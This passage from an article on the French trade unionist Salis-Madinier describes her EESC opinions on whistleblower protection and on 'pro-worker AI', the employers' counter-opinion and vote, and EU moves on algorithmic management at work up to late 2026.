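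The CGT also objected to leaving the rules on AI at work to a new international organisation in which large technology companies would have a major say. It wanted governments to negotiate a convention at the International Labour Organization, where unions vote alongside governments and employers. Salis-Madinier's commission had proposed a World AI Organization with seats for governments, companies, researchers, citizens and trade unions.

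## Her opinions as rapporteur at the EESC

### Whistleblowers

In October 2018 the EESC adopted an opinion on a draft EU directive to protect whistleblowers. The CFDT says it held the rapporteurship, but *Lanceurs d'alerte* (Portier and Mahieu, 2018) credits the union without naming an individual. The rapporteur was most likely Salis-Madinier, whose union portfolio covered whistleblowers by 2023 at the latest.

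The EESC asked for easier reporting procedures. It also wanted unions to advise and support whistleblowers, and to help negotiate each company's reporting system. An accountant who finds false invoices, for example, could talk to a union representative before deciding where to report them.

The European Parliament backed similar changes on 20 November 2018. *Protection et droits des lanceurs d'alerte* (Portier and Mahieu, 2018) said the vote drew on the EESC's opinion. That may be true, but the CFDT had an interest in saying so. Journalists' groups and charities were also lobbying for easier reporting.

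The final directive of 2019 came closest to what the unions wanted on reporting procedures. The Commission's draft would have made most employees report inside the company first, but the directive lets them go straight to a public authority. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, including union representatives. The unions got less on negotiation, because employers need union agreement to a reporting system only where national law requires it. The AI Act later extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

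In France, the CFDT and 16 other organisations set up the Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, which offers whistleblowers legal advice and psychological and social support. CFDT Cadres won a seat on its first board in November 2018. Such help is still needed, because the EESC found in a later evaluation covering France and four other countries that the directive had improved national laws but fear of retaliation still kept people from reporting.

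### The origin of the AI opinion

Salis-Madinier was the rapporteur of *Pro-worker AI*, which the EESC adopted on 22 January 2025. The Workers' Group had proposed an opinion on "trade unions' role in preventing and minimising the negative impacts" of AI at work, a title given in *Joint policy conference of the EESC Workers’ Group and FEPS*, IEU Monitoring's notice of an October 2024 event on the subject. The EESC later merged this proposal with a request from Poland, the incoming Council presidency, for an opinion on AI's potential and risks in employment. The merger gave the employers reason to expect a text with more on AI's potential.

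According to the EESC's *Record of the proceedings* (2025), the preparation involved about 40 experts and two foresight workshops, in which participants think through several possible futures. Salis-Madinier said the research took six months.

### The case for involving workers

Her starting point was that AI's effects on work are not predetermined. In a plenary debate on 23 January, the day after the vote, she said that much depends on why an employer introduces it. An employer who only wants to cut costs will tend to replace people, while one who wants better service and working conditions can use AI to support workers. Janine Berg, an economist at the ILO, also told members that the effect on jobs depends largely on management decisions. Berg thought AI could help when workers took it up to do their jobs better, but that results were mixed when management imposed it.

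Salis-Madinier gave examples of what can go wrong, such as software that hires or fires people without human supervision. She also said that Amazon's recruitment tool had systematically excluded women, which is too strong. The tool marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges or clubs, but Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Her other evidence was a survey of 6,300 employees in Sweden, Finland and Norway. The EESC's *Annex I to the minutes of the 593rd plenary session* (2025) records her saying that the survey showed employers increasingly used algorithms and AI, including to monitor staff, with notable implications for health, but gives no figures for those effects.

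The employers thought this picture was too bleak. Christa Schweng, an Austrian member of their group, called the opinion overly fearful, and Mira Maria Danisman of Finland said there was too little data on how European workplaces used AI to justify more rules. Salis-Madinier replied that the opinion reflected real conditions, not just fears.

In their counter-opinion, the employers cited an OECD survey in which about 80% of AI users in finance and manufacturing said it had improved their performance, while 8% said it had made it worse. This is good evidence about people who use AI but weak evidence about people managed by AI, who were Salis-Madinier's main concern. Danisman's point about data was fair at the time. The most recent figure in the counter-opinion was that 8% of EU companies used AI in 2023. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026)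 cites an EU survey from October 2026 in which 42% of small and mid-sized companies said they used AI or algorithmic management. The 8% and 42% figures measure different things, but employers can no longer say that these systems are rare.

She then argued that harm is less likely when workers help decide how their employer uses AI. The employers accepted this in principle. They wanted strong social dialogue, endorsed the human-in-command approach, and cited a 2020 agreement on digitalisation between European unions and employers' organisations. But they wanted dialogue to follow each country's existing rules and practices, whereas the EESC called for "enforced" social dialogue whenever an employer deploys AI.

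This difference matters most where unions are weak. Several members said that in many countries collective bargaining covers too few workers to protect them. A Swedish bank and its union can probably negotiate over a new scoring tool without help from Brussels, whereas a call centre with no union or works council has nobody to start those negotiations.

Some newer evidence suggests that participation helps. Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano describe an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting the workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. The sample is very small, and German employers are more used to works councils than most.

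### Whether existing law is enough

The sharpest disagreement was over Salis-Madinier's third step, that existing law leaves gaps. Isabel Yglesias, who presented the employers' counter-opinion, said there were no gaps and that 116 EU laws already covered AI.

That number is misleading because it covers all the laws in the EU's digital agenda, while the counter-opinion lists only six that protect people at work. Those six offer real protection. For example, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as recruitment software, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the employers overstated some of them. They wrote that the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions in employment, but the rule has exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract.

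The gaps are easier to see with the warehouse scanner that warns a picker whose daily average falls below a fixed target. The AI Act may not apply, because a timer with a threshold may not count as AI. The GDPR limits what the employer can do with the data, but a company can comply with it and still set a target that exhausts people. EU rules on platform work don't cover the picker, who has an ordinary job. Aloisi and De Stefano make the same general argument, so Salis-Madinier's view has support from outside the unions.

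The employers also objected to the timing. The AI Act had come into force less than six months earlier, and most of it did not yet apply. In *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, republished by the Bulgarian employers' association BIA, the group's president, Stefano Mallia, argued that changing the rules before anyone had implemented them would discourage investment. This is a good reason not to rewrite the AI Act so soon, but it's less persuasive for the scanner, since fully implementing the existing laws would still not affect the target.

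Sophia Reisecker spoke against the counter-opinion. She said it offered no concrete answer to workers' concerns and no practical examples of the social dialogue it praised. She also argued that a lack of investment, not regulation, held back innovation in Europe. Giulia Barbucci thought a uniform legal framework would give both companies and workers clearer guarantees. Salis-Madinier similarly warned that without one, countries would pass differing laws, which is a problem for any company that wants to use one scheduling system in ten countries.

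### The legal changes the EESC sought

The last step was a call for an "ad hoc EU legal instrument", a new law to make social dialogue on AI enforceable. The day after the vote, however, Salis-Madinier told the plenary that the EU did not necessarily need new legislation and should adapt existing laws. These positions are compatible if the new instrument mainly extends existing rules, as most of the changes listed in *Pro-worker AI*, the EESC's summary of the opinion, would do. The distinction matters little to employers who would have to follow the extended rules.

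Article 88 of the GDPR allows national laws and company agreements to add to the regulation's rules on employees' data, for instance by banning the use of office chat logs in appraisals. These additions are optional, and where there are none, employees have only the GDPR's general protections. The EESC wanted the new instrument to make the article easier to enforce.

The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law, covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery couriers and ride-hailing drivers. It gives them the right to know about the automated systems that manage them, to have a human review important decisions, and to contest those decisions. The EESC wanted to extend these protections to all workers. A warehouse picker disciplined by software, for example, would gain a right to human review similar to that of a courier whose account is suspended.

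The employers attacked this proposal, saying the directive's chapter on algorithmic management was designed for platforms and should not be a blueprint for other companies. They have a point about cost. A platform runs almost entirely on its algorithm and can afford specialists to document it, while a bakery with 12 employees may just have bought a program to plan shifts. But software can lead to a worker losing pay or a job in either business, so the better answer is probably lighter duties for small employers and for simple tools.

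Salis-Madinier did not originate the idea of a directive on algorithmic systems at work. The European Trade Union Confederation's resolution *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025) repeats a demand for one from 2022 and calls the platform rules a strong foundation for it. Her contribution was to get a similar proposal through a committee in which unions hold only about a third of the seats.

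**Directive 2002/14/EC** is the 2002 law on consulting workers' representatives about substantial changes at work. The EESC wanted stronger rules when an employer introduces high-risk AI. One difficulty is the word "substantial", since management can call a new ranking feature in existing personnel software a routine update. Another is timing, because representatives who hear about a system a week before installation can't do much to change it.

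The GDPR requires an employer to carry out an impact assessment before it starts a particularly risky use of personal data. Platforms have to show the result to staff representatives, but other employers generally don't, and the EESC wanted to extend the duty to them. This seems the least burdensome item on the list, because the employer has to write the assessment anyway.

The AI Act requires a different assessment, which covers a system's effects on fundamental rights. But this requirement applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services. The EESC wanted the suppliers of high-risk systems to carry out this assessment before anyone deploys them. This would spare small employers a task they have little expertise in. However, a supplier doesn't know how supervisors in a particular workplace will use its software, so its assessment could not replace one done there.

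The EESC's remaining requests were milder. It asked for guidance on how the EU's 1989 law on health and safety applies to AI, and on how suppliers may test AI systems under real working conditions. It also supported quick implementation of the AI Act's requirement that employers ensure their staff understand the AI they use.

### The votes

The plenary first rejected the counter-opinion by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, and then adopted the opinion by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions.

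The counter-opinion won 43% of the 259 votes cast, far above the quarter it needed for a place in the appendix. The EESC Employers' Group (2025) announced that the counter-opinion had received a third of the votes, which understates the result. It would have replaced Salis-Madinier's text if 13 of the members who voted against it had voted for it. The Committee's three groups are roughly similar in size, so some of the civil society group probably voted with the employers, though most of that group must have sided with the unions.

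Salis-Madinier told the plenary that she had accommodated amendments and offered compromises, but that the counter-opinion had been unavoidable. That is plausible, because the two sides disagreed about whether the EU should legislate at all, and better wording would not have settled that. The counter-opinion still weakened a text about cooperation between employers and workers. An official who wanted to ignore the text could point to the appendix, where the employers reject the text's main demand.

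### The Commission's response and EU law in late 2026

Roxana Mînzatu, the European Commission's executive vice-president for social rights and jobs, attended the debate on 23 January. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work* reported that she was determined to push for new legislation. The minutes record a more cautious promise to present an initiative on algorithmic management and to check whether existing law was sufficient, with more legislation if necessary. She also said the Commission was ready to issue explicit guidance, as the opinion recommended.

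Mînzatu already had instructions in her mission letter to prepare an initiative on algorithmic management and possibly a law on AI at work. The employers quoted these instructions with regret in their counter-opinion. The opinion may have strengthened her position, but it did not put the subject on the Commission's agenda.

The Commission also sent the EESC a formal written reply, which the EESC lists as *SOC/803 Follow-up from the Commission*. Parliament added to the pressure on 17 December 2025 by adopting a resolution with recommendations to the Commission on algorithmic management. Under the EU treaty, Parliament can ask for a proposal this way but cannot write one itself. The Commission answered on 10 March 2026, and Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* described the Commission as keeping its intentions vague.

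That same month the EESC returned to the subject in an opinion on job quality, which Cyprus had requested during its presidency of the Council. The rapporteur was Nicoletta Merlo, an Italian trade unionist, rather than Salis-Madinier. According to the EESC (2026), the Committee used the opinion to call for strict limits on monitoring, firm restrictions on emotional tracking and biometric surveillance, and a right for workers to understand and challenge decisions that affect their careers. It also said that employers' existing health and safety duties cover stress from constant monitoring. In its reply, *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026), the European Commission promised to take the recommendations into account when preparing a Quality Jobs Act.

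That act is now the most likely route to what Salis-Madinier wanted. The Commission first consulted unions and employers between December 2025 and January 2026, then opened a second consultation on 20 July. Algorithmic management and AI at work was one of five subjects, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, support for workers through economic change, and enforcement. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) noted that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five. The ETUC complained, in a statement carried by industriAll Europe, that the Commission was still considering non-legislative options, which the ETUC thought would not work.

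On 30 November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. It would then be only a proposal, and Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text. If it were a directive, governments would also need time to write it into national law. Warehouse workers are unlikely to gain any new rights from it before 2028.

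The Platform Work Directive shows how slow this can be. The EU adopted it in 2024, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. On the day of the deadline, the Commission was urging them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The rules the EESC wanted to extend to everyone were therefore only just starting to apply to platform workers, and there is little experience yet of how well they work.

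Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its wider duties for high-risk systems at work were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027. In its reply to Merlo's opinion, the Commission said it was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.
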